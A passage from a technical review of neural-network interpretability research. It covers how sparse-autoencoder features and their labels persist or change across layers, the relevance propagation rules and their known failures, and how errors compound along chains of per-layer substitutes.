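The team's main explanation is that the early SAEs differ in sparsity. On average, 141 features are active per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and features are hard to pair one to one when one SAE uses twice as many as the other. SAEs with more similar sparsity gave better reconstructions of the next layer's activity. However, the original SAEs are similarly sparse from layer 5 to layer 9, with 68 to 73 active features, so uneven sparsity can't easily explain the low agreement there. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may have several meanings, which would make their labels poor.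 This would fit their finding that matched features in early layers were still active together to some extent, even though their labels almost never agreed.

The judge saw only the labels, and labels of the same feature can differ between layers. Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for the word "panic" through six layers of GPT-2 small, with correlations of at least 0.96 from each layer to the next. Its labels include "instances of the word 'panic'" at one layer and a sense of urgency or crisis at another. Comparing labels in neighbouring layers can pass on a bad label, but it can also correct one, because some disagreements expose mistakes. For example, one label described padding and cushioning, but the feature's activity correlated at 0.99 with that of a next-layer feature whose label mentioned flat objects used for writing and gaming. The first feature's top tokens showed that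 it responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

### What chaining adds

Direct and composed matching start from the same feature and end in the same layer, and they use the same SAEs, labels and judge. A bad label at either end lowers both scores, and so does a real change in what the network represents. The methods differ only in the steps between, so the difference between their scores isolates the error that chaining adds. This difference is zero for neighbouring layers, where the methods are identical.

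After one wrong step, a composed match usually stays wrong. If the path moves from "dog" to "wolf" at layer 13, correct matching afterwards will follow "wolf", and only a second mistake that happens to undo the first would bring it back to "dog". If each step were right 95% of the time and no path ever returned, about 60% of paths would still be right after ten steps. Balagansky and colleagues did not measure how often single steps are right, but the widening gap is what one would expect if errors accumulate.

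The gap is a net figure, because direct matching can also miss a feature whose direction changes gradually. Suppose the direction turns by 10 degrees at every layer. Directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.98, so composed matching can follow the feature. After nine layers the direction has turned by 90 degrees, and a direct comparison gives a cosine of 0. Laptev and colleagues compose short matches because they argue that meanings change too much between distant layers for direct matching. Wherever this happens, composition helps, so the measured gap understates the errors that composition adds elsewhere.

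The experiment also tests only whether a label can be copied from one feature to a single matching feature in a later layer. A researcher who notices at layer 13 that "dog" has combined with "barking" can write a new label for the combination, which a one-to-one match cannot represent. The decline in agreement therefore shows only that single features persist less well, and doesn't cover every way a later label could be derived from earlier ones.

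### Features that persist

In a much larger study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six language models to see how closely a feature's direction and label persist together. For features in neighbouring layers, they measured how many standard deviations the cosine was above that of random pairs. To compare the labels, they turned each into a vector that represents its meaning and took the cosine.

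A strongly persistent direction is a good sign that the label will carry over. In GPT-2 small, pairs more than 50 standard deviations above random had an average label similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for pairs less than 5 standard deviations above. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

However, the strongly persistent pairs are unusual. Cho and colleagues inspected them and found mostly features for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". A label for a single name is easy to write and will come out nearly the same at both layers. The comparison also leaves out pairs between 5 and 50 standard deviations, so it doesn't show how quickly labels diverge as their directions diverge.

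Few feature directions persist from layer 0 to layer 1. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features at layer 0 had no partner at layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3, a lenient threshold that allows an angle of up to 73 degrees. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16% lacked a partner. In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% were unmatched at the first step, 51.9% at the second and under 5% in later layers.

Where the SAEs read the model helps explain the break in GPT-2. As Balcells and colleagues describe, they read the residual stream at the start of each layer, so "layer 0" holds the token's starting vector before any block has added to it. The first step therefore compares this vector with the result of a whole layer of processing. Even across this step, where most directions have no match, the "panic" feature's activity had a correlation of 0.97 with that of its partner, so a feature can keep responding to the same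 word.

Balcells and colleagues compared features by activity, counting a feature as passed through if its correlation with some next-layer feature was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging when the labels of paired features seemed equivalent. At each layer, more than half of the features had no such partner, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. The same set of SAEs therefore seems to change most near the end when features are compared by activity, but most at the start when they are compared by direction. The difference in strictness between the two criteria may explain part of this.

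### New features from old ones

Many features without a counterpart may be the results of computation. Laptev and colleagues sorted features in Gemma 2 2B by where their directions could have come from. They compared each feature in a layer's output with the features in the previous residual stream, the MLP block's output and the attention block's output:

| Best match in the previous stream | Best match in a block's output | Likely origin |
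|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over unchanged |
| high | high | an existing feature that a block has processed |
| low | high | a new feature from the block |
| low | low | unexplained by cosine |

Linking these matches across layers gives a flow graph that traces a feature back to its apparent origins. In the first five or so layers, many active features had no active match anywhere. From about layer 16 on, a growing share of features came from the previous stream alone. After layer 18, fewer came from the MLP block, so the later layers seem to create fewer new features.

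To check the matches, the team removed a feature's closest match from the activity and looked at whether the feature switched off. This worked much better than removing one at random from the five closest. Each test covered only a single layer, though, so it can't show that a whole flow graph across 20 layers is right. The graphs also helped steer a model toward or away from a topic, but the team steered using only features whose labels stayed relevant, so this success is only weak evidence of how often labels carry over.

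Balcells and colleagues found later features that look like logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 features are also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Either earlier label alone would be too broad for the later feature, but the two combined are roughly right. The researchers compare this to an AND gate. However, their necessity score shows only that the later feature requires both earlier ones, whereas an AND gate would also be active whenever both of them are.

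Combining earlier features adds uncertainty. If each of two earlier features is active 99% of the time that the later one is, both are active at least 98% of that time, and this minimum falls with each additional input. Some features also become more specific with depth. For example, one early feature responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related feature two layers later responds mainly to evidence in court.

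Cosine similarity is a poor guide to computations like these. If three perpendicular directions of equal length add up to a new one, its cosine with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. An MLP block can read one direction and write another that is perpendicular to it, which makes the cosine between them 0.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how many connections between features cosine similarity misses. Between layers 7 and 8 of the small language model Pythia-160M, they looked for triples in which a feature already in the stream and a feature in the MLP block's output together predict a feature in the next layer. When they removed the MLP feature's contribution, the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of these 38,125 triples, the later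 feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both earlier features. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62% of them.

A high cosine was still informative. Removing the MLP feature had a strong effect in 70% of triples where its cosine with the later feature was at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. In the larger Gemma-3-4B, cosine missed 53.6% of the strong cases, but the team tested only the 30,000 most promising triples there, so the share across all triples could be higher or lower.

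Removing the MLP feature does not show that the feature already in the stream also matters, so the team removed the stream feature instead in a smaller test on about 4,000 high-ranking pairs. In 92% of them, the MLP feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Many of these links probably run through the MLP block, where the direction changes, so tracking a label by direction alone would miss them.

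### Similar directions with different effects

A label can also become misleading while the direction stays the same, because later blocks may use that direction differently or few blocks may be left to use it. Balcells and colleagues raise a related concern about cosine matching. They note that the organisation of the residual stream may shift over many layers, so that similar directions no longer have similar meanings.

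Cho and colleagues tested how a feature's effect depends on depth, using features that respond to a single word and its variants. They subtracted these features from the model's activity one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for that word. They did the same with random features of similar activation. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE set and layer, removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the random ones.

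Removing a feature lowered the word's score more in late layers than in early ones. In Gemma-2-2B, with the SAE set Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With a second SAE set for the same model, the drops were 0.006 and 0.182. In the two Gemma models compared, however, removing an early feature caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance in later layers as removing a late one.

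Much of this second difference may arise because early features have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter has about 22 later layers to disturb, while one in the last quarter has two or three. The number of later layers does not explain the rise in the direct effect on the output. Because of that rise, the label "the word 'triangle'" can describe what activates an early and a late feature equally accurately, yet leave out that only the late one has much direct effect on the output.

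The experiment compares different features at different depths and doesn't follow one direction through the network. Its results are therefore consistent with a direction being put to a new use, but don't prove it. Such reuse remains the least well documented way for a copied label to fail. The effects also vary with the SAEs. When a feature was removed in Gemma-2 models, the word returned to near its previous rank at the same layer in 62 to 71% of cases. In two 8-billion-parameter models with the Llama Scope SAEs, this happened in 96 to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features there carry the same information. The SAEs may not be the only cause of the difference, since the models differ too.

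### Lost meaning or new computation

The lowest match rate comes from Geneformer, a model whose input is a list of genes ranked by how active they are in a cell. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on each of the model's 18 layers and found that only 2 to 3% of features had a match in the neighbouring layer. Of about 4,600 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 on.

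This rate depends heavily on what counts as a match:

| Network and study | Criterion | Features with a match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Cho and colleagues) | cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0, 84% from layer 1, 60–70% later |
| Gemma-2-2B (Cho and colleagues) | cosine of at least 0.3 | 17% from layer 0, 48% from layer 1, over 95% later |
| GPT-2 small (Balcells and colleagues) | activity correlation of at least 0.95 | under half, falling to about 20% |
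| Geneformer (Kendiukhov) | cosine above 0.7 | 2–3% |

Kendiukhov's test requires a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most 46 degrees, so many pairs that Cho and colleagues accepted would have failed it. The studies also used different models and trained their SAEs differently, and they don't show which of these differences explain why their results differ.

Kendiukhov's results suggest that meaning remains even when features no longer match across layers. Instead of written labels, the study used biological annotations, which a feature has if the genes that most activate it belong together in biological databases. At layer 0, nearly 60% of the features that lasted for at most three layers had an annotation, compared with 3.7% of the few that lasted longer. At every layer, 45 to 59% of features had one, but the annotated features differed between layers. Kendiukhov concludes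 that the model rebuilds its features at each layer.

Features in layers far apart also tended to be active together. Kendiukhov compared layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17. In each comparison, at least 97% of the features in the earlier layer had a partner in the later layer that was active with them at least eight times as often as chance would predict. In scGPT, a second cell model, the shares ranged from 63% to 96%. These links don't establish that one feature causes another, because both might respond to the same gene. Each feature also had thousands of possible partners, which made a match more likely.

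Some linked features have labels that differ but are biologically related. For example, a layer-0 feature for the regulation of mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, is linked to a layer-5 feature for autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts. mTORC1 does regulate autophagy, but copying the first label to the layer-5 feature would still be wrong. In five of the nine strongest links that the study lists, the later feature has no annotation, so nobody can yet judge whether meaning carried over.

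Balcells and colleagues tested whether vanished features in GPT-2 might still be present in the next layer but missing from its SAE. They looked for the features' directions in the part of that layer's activity that the SAE fails to reproduce. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the features may have split or merged with others. This test would also miss a feature that the network has rotated to a new direction.

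Low match rates can also come from the SAEs themselves. The artificial-activity experiment by Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can miss most of the true features. If two SAEs each find a random 40% of the same set of true features, only 40% of the first SAE's features will have a partner in the second, even if the network changed nothing between the two layers. Match rates between layers therefore mean little without a baseline, which researchers could get by training two SAEs on the same layer and matching their features.

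*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria et al., 2026) uses two tests to address this ambiguity in image models. The first applies an SAE from one layer to the activity of another and checks whether each feature still responds to the same images. A feature can fail this test because it has disappeared, but also because it has rotated or split. The second test uses a separate SAE trained on the other layer and looks for the feature most similar to the original. This can find a rotated feature, but only if the second SAE has learned it. Each feature receives the higher of its two scores, which reduces the number of features wrongly counted as gone but may also count more chance resemblances as matches.

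Given these results, a low match rate is weak evidence that meaning is lost, and Droste and colleagues' removals show that strong links often exist without a match. The results are much better evidence against copying labels from one layer to the next. Except for the most persistent features, a label at a later layer has to come either from new examples or from an account of how several earlier features combine.

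### Training features to line up

Another approach is to train the features so that they correspond across layers from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder. It reads the activity $h^\ell$ of several layers at once, computes a single list of features $z$, and reconstructs every layer from that list:

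$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell U^\ell h^\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^\ell = D^\ell z + c^\ell$$

In a crosscoder, a feature has one activation shared across layers but a different direction at each layer, given by its column in each $D^\ell$. The feature can therefore rotate from layer to layer and still count as one feature, so there is no need to match features between layers. Crosscoders also work on other sets of related activations. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used them to follow features through successive snapshots of a model in training.

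In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) kept separate features at each layer but trained them to predict the next layer's features. Training starts at the output, where the features must account for the model's predictions, and proceeds backward to the input. In eight language models, neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with comparable sparse features trained without this objective. Changing only how the features are trained can therefore raise the match rate, even though the network stays the same.

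A higher match rate obtained this way does not necessarily mean a more accurate account, because training for predictability favours predictable features, which may not be the ones the network relies on most. Kaneko and colleagues therefore also switched features off to check their effects. A crosscoder is designed to give a feature the same label at every layer, so using one means assuming that the label carries over. A label such as "city names" still has to be tested at both layer 4 and layer 20 to see whether it describes what the feature does at each.

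## Tracing an output backward through the layers

A chain can also run from the output to the input. The researcher picks one output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer. The researcher then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer earlier, and so on back to the pixels. This gives every neuron and pixel a number for how much it contributed to the score. The numbers don't label the neurons, but they measure how strong the links are for one input, so researchers can see which few neurons are worth labelling. Attribution graphs apply a similar trace to sparse features.

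### The relevance rule

The best-known method of this kind is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own score. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons $i$ one layer earlier, in proportion to what they contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

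Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to neuron $j$. For each $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so $j$ passes on what it received. The total at every layer equals the output score, apart from small amounts that constant terms absorb. This property is called conservation.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output shows how the rule works. Let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, with

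$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 = 6$$

The output has a relevance of 6, to which $h_1$ contributed 4 and $h_2$ contributed 2. Both inputs contributed equally to $h_1$, so each gets 2 of its 4. The value of $h_2$ is 1, made up of 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$, so the inputs get 3 and −2 times its relevance of 2, which is 6 and −4. In total, $x_1$ gets 8 and $x_2$ gets −2, which add up to the output's 6.

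Fractions like 3 and −2 become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 would give fractions of 300 and −299. One remedy is the ε-rule, which adds a small number to the denominator. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes this rule for transformers. Another remedy is to treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the general form, called the αβ-rule. It multiplies the shares among positive contributions by α and subtracts β times the shares among negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 keeps only the positive contributions, which in the example gives all of $h_2$'s relevance to $x_1$.

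### Why a correct total can hide wrong shares

We can compare both rules with the effect of setting one input at a time to zero. Without $x_1$ the output falls from 6 to 2, and without $x_2$ it rises from 6 to 8.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Positive-only rule | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Drop in output when the input is removed | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The basic rule matches the removal test for $x_2$ but doubles the effect of $x_1$. The positive-only rule matches the test for $x_1$ but has the wrong sign for $x_2$. We can't use conservation to choose between the rules, because any fractions that add up to 1 conserve the total relevance, even if we ignore the weights and split it equally at every step.

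Each input's share of the relevance can even depend on how a programmer arranged the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, are multiplied to get 24. A common rule for products gives half of the relevance to each factor. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both versions compute the same function, and removing any one input reduces the output to zero in either.

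The team then built two small image networks with the same weights and outputs, differing only in the order of two matrix multiplications. Their relevance maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlations with the effect of removing single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither map described that effect. Integrated gradients, a different method, gave identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects. A method can therefore assign the same shares in equivalent networks and still get them wrong.

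### When the map stops depending on the output

The main negative result about these methods comes from older image classifiers. For a whole layer, a relevance rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z$, whose column $j$ holds the fractions that neuron $j$ passes on. The map at the input of a network with $L$ layers is then

$$R^{0} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R^{L}$$

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that under the positive-only rule, this product approaches a rank-one matrix as layers are added. All columns of a rank-one matrix point in the same direction, so the map has the same pattern whichever output it is meant to explain, and only its overall scale can change.

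The reason is that the rule keeps taking averages. Each column of $Z_1$ consists of non-negative fractions that add up to 1, and so does each column of $Z_2$. Each column of the product $Z_1Z_2$ is therefore a weighted average of the columns of $Z_1$, and averages lie closer together than the things they average. In the worked example, $h_1$ passes on the fractions (0.5, 0.5) and $h_2$ passes on (1, 0). If every layer of a deeper network used these same fractions, the shares at the input would be:

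| Layers | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.666, 0.334) | 0.001 |

Under the basic rule, the fractions are (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). Because some are negative, the products are no longer averages, and the columns can diverge. The argument also fails if two neurons depend on entirely separate parts of the earlier layers, because their shares never mix. Mixing is slower in convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a patch of the image.

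Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the relevance at the last layer with random vectors, tracing pairs of them back through trained networks, and computing the cosine between the two vectors in each pair along the way. They used 200 images and two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Almost every modified rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99, including the αβ-rule with its usual setting of 2 and 1. On a network with only six layers, the positive-only rule had a median cosine above 0.999999. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

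The basic rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. Both pass back negative relevance and let it mix with the positive. When the team removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the problem. Using the basic rule for only the last few layers helped less. On VGG-16, these layers could then change how strongly the map highlighted broad regions, but not which details it showed within them.

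### Why gradients become noisy

The basic rule has a different weakness. In a simple ReLU network, it gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that input. In deep networks, gradients can vary almost at random from one input to the next.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) counts paths to explain why the gradients for two inputs become less correlated as a ReLU network gets deeper. Each gradient is a sum over all paths on which every neuron is active. Suppose that half of the neurons in each layer are active for one input, and a quarter are active for both that input and another. Then half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second. Over $L$ layers, the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common falls to $1/2^L$. The correlation between the two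 gradients falls with it, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a copy of its input, as in a transformer. The copy passes gradients back unchanged. At each layer, the copy adds as much to what the two gradients have in common as to their size, while the block adds only half as much to what they have in common as to their size. The correlation therefore falls by a factor of $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2})/(1+1) = \tfrac{3}{4}$ per layer, which leaves about 0.06 after ten layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity within each block, slows the decline further, to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales the blocks' outputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 in a 100-layer network.

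These figures are for networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise. Transformers also use a different kind of normalisation. The figures are therefore a reason to expect less noise in transformers than in plain networks of the same depth, but we can't use them to predict how much less.

### Randomising the layers

A relevance map often looks convincing because it outlines the object in the picture, but an edge detector does that too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In a second version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others as trained.

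Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, did not. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised, but in their own tests the method was still insensitive to the last layer. With gradient times input, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the absolute values after many layers had been randomised.

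The test has problems of its own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did badly on it, yet clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the model's score. They gave two reasons:

- A map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The test therefore favours noisy methods.
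- Randomising a layer may leave much of the network's behaviour in place. In a 34-layer residual network, randomising one late layer hardly changed the output scores, because most of the signal went around it. An accurate map should then hardly change either.

The result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the answer. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it as a way to rank methods.

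The rank-one result holds despite their criticism. Sixt and colleagues made their cosine measurements without changing the network's weights, and the trained VGG-16 gives cats and spaniels different scores. If the maps for the two classes are the same, they can't explain that difference.

*Playing the Network Backward* distinguishes a relevance map from the calculation behind it, and treats relevance as a distribution over all backward paths through the network. After a vision transformer was fully randomised, the map from an αβ-rule still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original. But randomising only the first layer had already changed the distribution over paths almost as much as possible. The map hid this change because it adds up all the paths that end at each pixel. A layer-by-layer account might therefore retain information that the final map loses.

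### Rules for transformers

Attention blocks don't fit the basic rule because they multiply attention weights by vectors called values, and both depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The normalisation steps divide each vector by a measure of its size. Early versions of LRP for transformers avoided some of the difficulty by leaving out the MLP blocks, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes.

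*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for passing relevance back through each operation. For a product, the rule splits relevance equally between the two factors. For the softmax, it uses a linear approximation, whose constant term absorbs part of the relevance. For normalisation, it treats the divisor as fixed and passes relevance through unchanged. An older method, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as fixed, so all the relevance goes through the values.

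To test the rules, the team replaced parts of the input with a neutral value, once from the most relevant part down and once from the least relevant part up. A good ranking makes the model's confidence fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
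| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which suppresses noise. Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise in vision transformers but none in language models, so they used the rule only for vision transformers. AttnLRP's lead over gradient times input on Llama 2 must therefore come from how it handles operations such as softmax and normalisation.

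The method also picks out neurons to label. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons was in layer 17, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. When the team switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets in layer 18, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but such a strong intervention doesn't test whether the method assigned them the right shares of relevance.

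The ranking changes under a different test by You and colleagues, who removed one word at a time from the input of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and compared the effect with each word's relevance. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP but only 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Treating the attention weights as fixed helped most in the middle and late layers, so AttnLRP's softmax rule seems to cause most of its error there. This test also has limits, because removing single words can miss words that matter only together.

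More recent work shows that conservation can fail without any visible sign. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five vision transformers that shrink the image in stages, using plain gradients wherever no rule existed. Deep in these networks, the total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The zeros come from normalisation steps. Doubling such a step's whole input leaves its output unchanged, so the input's contributions, measured by gradients, must sum to zero. The maps still highlighted the right objects because some points can still score higher than others when the total is zero.

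Nishankar and colleagues fixed this with four rules that together cover most attention designs. For the attention step they chose CP-LRP, which retained 0.82 of the relevance, over AttnLRP's softmax rule, which retained 0.29 but located objects better on a standard vision transformer. They also found that a common faithfulness score was no better than noise on their models, which are so robust that masking an important region barely changes the prediction.

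In *Playing the Network Backward*, the best method also depended on the test. On 565 images, AttnLRP performed best when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first, but a new variant of the αβ-rule placed more of its relevance on the object (0.71 compared with 0.64). Relevance on the object is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because the network may be using the background.

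LRP's advantage over raw gradients extends beyond text and images. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), LRP scored 1.20, 1.09 and 4.95 for faithfulness on three cell-data transformers, while gradient times input scored −0.60, −0.12 and 0.27. The researchers then used the same test to choose each model's rules, so the scores for the chosen rules would need checking on new data.

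### Depth or the rule?

Convergence to rank one requires both many layers and a rule with few or no negative fractions. A different rule avoids it in the same network, so it is not a general limit on backward tracing. Noisy gradients have more to do with depth itself, because they reflect how the network responds to small changes. Residual connections reduce the noise. A rule can also smooth it out, but as Nishankar and colleagues note, the γ-rule makes maps cleaner by biasing them toward positive contributions.

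The other failures don't require a deep network. Multiplying just three numbers makes the shares depend on the order of computation, and one unhandled normalisation step makes the total zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers left unstated. For the vision transformer in the table, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06 without any change to the network, which shows how much the rule affects the result.

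For transformers, a poor backward trace is currently more likely to come from the rule than from the number of layers. But the faithfulness tests compare rules mostly on models much smaller than today's, and they score only the finished map. You et al. come closest to separating the layers by changing the rule in one layer at a time. Their experiment still doesn't follow a wrong share from the layer where it arises back to the input, so it can't show whether the error grows or shrinks on the way.

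## How errors at single layers grow, cancel or fade

If a substitute reproduces every layer of a 20-layer network to within 5%, the substitute as a whole may be nearly right or completely wrong. The result depends on whether later layers amplify or shrink the errors that reach them, and on whether errors from different layers point the same way.

### A bound on the total error

Let $f_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ computes and $\hat f_\ell$ its substitute. The network and the chain of substitutes start from the same input, and their activations after layer $\ell$ are $x_\ell$ and $\hat x_\ell$. The difference between them has two parts:

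$$\hat x_\ell - x_\ell = \big[\hat f_\ell(\hat x_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(\hat x_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[f_\ell(\hat x_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\big]$$

The first bracket is the new error, which arises because the substitute and the real layer give different outputs for the same input. Call its maximum size $e_\ell$. The second bracket is what the real layer makes of the error it receives. If the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most $g_\ell$, its gain, then the size $E_\ell$ of the total error obeys

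$$E_\ell \le e_\ell + g_\ell E_{\ell-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_L \le \sum_{k=1}^{L} e_k \; g_{k+1}\, g_{k+2} \cdots g_L$$

Each layer's error therefore counts once, multiplied by the gains of all the layers after it. With an error of 5% at every layer and the same gain throughout, the totals are:

| Gain | Total after 20 layers | Total after 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | at most 25% | at most 25% |
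| 1, independent random errors | about 22% | about 32% |
| 1 | at most 100% | at most 200% |
| 1.2 | at most about 930% | at most about 37,000% |

With a gain of 0.8, an error shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten layers, so only the most recent errors matter and the total levels off. The row for random errors gives a typical size, not a bound. Independent random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the errors add up and the total is $5\% \times \sqrt{20}$. Randomness doesn't help much if the gain is above 1. With a gain of 1.2, independent errors still reach about 290% after 20 layers.

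Real networks depart from these assumptions. A researcher usually measures $e$ on the network's own activations, but in a chain each substitute receives an input that earlier substitutes have disturbed, and its error on that input may be larger. The gain is a worst case over all directions and inputs, while a real layer stretches some differences and shrinks others. In a transformer, an error that a block doesn't respond to passes along the residual stream with a gain of 1, but it can still shrink relative to the stream, which usually grows with depth.

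### Reliability over many links

Later layers cannot shrink a wrong label the way they can shrink a numerical error. Suppose each link has a 95% chance of passing on the right meaning, links fail independently, and one failure makes every label inherited after it wrong. The chance that the meaning survives 20 links is then $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At 99% per link it is about 82%, and a 90% chance would require about 99.5% per link.

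When 20 links are each right on an average of 95% of prompts, the accuracy of the whole chain depends on how much their failures overlap. If all the links fail on the same 5% of prompts, the chain is right on the other 95%. If no two links fail on the same prompt, the failures cover every prompt, and the chain is never right as a whole.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper on superposition, describes a similar gap within a single layer. A layer can have an expected error rate below $10^{-21}$ per logic gate and still fail on most inputs, though only if it has an astronomical number of gates. The same effect occurs at a small scale. If an explanation contains 100 labels and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

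The other assumptions can make the estimate too pessimistic. If a researcher writes independent labels at every fifth layer, an inherited label is never more than five links from an independent one, and the chance that all five links hold is $0.95^5$, or 77%. A label can also rest on several links. If each label rests on three and is right whenever at least two of them hold, the reliability per layer rises from 95% to 99.3%, and about 86% of meanings survive 20 layers. This again assumes that the links fail independently.

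### Activation plateaus

How much a numerical error grows or shrinks can be studied directly by disturbing an activation and following the effect. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this near the start of GPT-2 small. They ran ten-token pieces of web text through the model and rotated the last token's residual stream toward a random direction without changing its length. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

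A rotation of 40 degrees is a large disturbance. It moves a vector by 68% of its length, while a 5% error corresponds to a rotation of about 3 degrees. The researchers call the flat region around a real activation a plateau, and they found none when they started from a randomly generated vector.

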